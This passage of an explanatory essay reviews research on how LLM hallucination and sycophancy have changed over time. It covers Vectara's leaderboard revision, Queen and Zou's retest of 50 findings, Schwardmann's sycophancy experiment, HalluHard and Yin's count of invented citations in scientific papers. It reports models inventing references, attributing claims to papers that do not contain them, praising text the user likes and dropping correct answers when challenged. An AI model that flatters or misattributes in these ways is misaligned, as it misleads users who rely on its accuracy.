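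Vectara has since replaced its test. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the next generation of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard*, too many models had clustered at the top, so the company revised the prompt and switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, many longer and harder. A model that scored 2% on the old set and 8% on the new one hasn't necessarily become less faithful.

### Fewer invented references, more tailored praise

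The best evidence on long-term trends comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, in which the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened.

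In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that invented citations had become rare, though some models still produce them. Invented software packages and errors about specialised subjects had also become less common, but had not become rare.

One of the three findings that grew stronger is that models praise a text more when the user has said they like it. This is narrower than a general rise in agreement. The finding that models give up a correct answer when the user objects, another classic form of sycophancy, is among the six of 11 findings on sycophancy and deception that have expired. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic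 over time and that participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

Invented references nearly disappeared while tailored praise increased. These trends rule out a simple version of the human-approval explanation, in which more training on approval makes every such problem worse. Approval from raters could still be the single cause of both false statements and flattery if developers suppressed only one of them. Developers had reason to target invented references, which embarrassed users in public, and could easily check for them with a program, whereas praise has no correct answer to compare it with. The trends would also fit a version of the explanation in which raters and users now punish the errors they have learned to notice.

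The errors that remain fit that second version. On HalluHard, models with search mostly cite real papers but attribute claims to them that they don't contain, which a reader can discover only by opening the paper. Two other explanations also fit this pattern. Titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details appear mainly in its full text, so a model may have learned the titles better, as Fan and colleagues suggest. Pang and colleagues' image experiment also showed that training with correct reference answers, with no human rater involved, can remove obvious errors faster than elusive ones.

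The number of errors in circulation can grow even as new models' error rates fall. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. The number had risen sharply as researchers took up language models, and it depends on how many people use them, which models they choose and whether they check the output. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.
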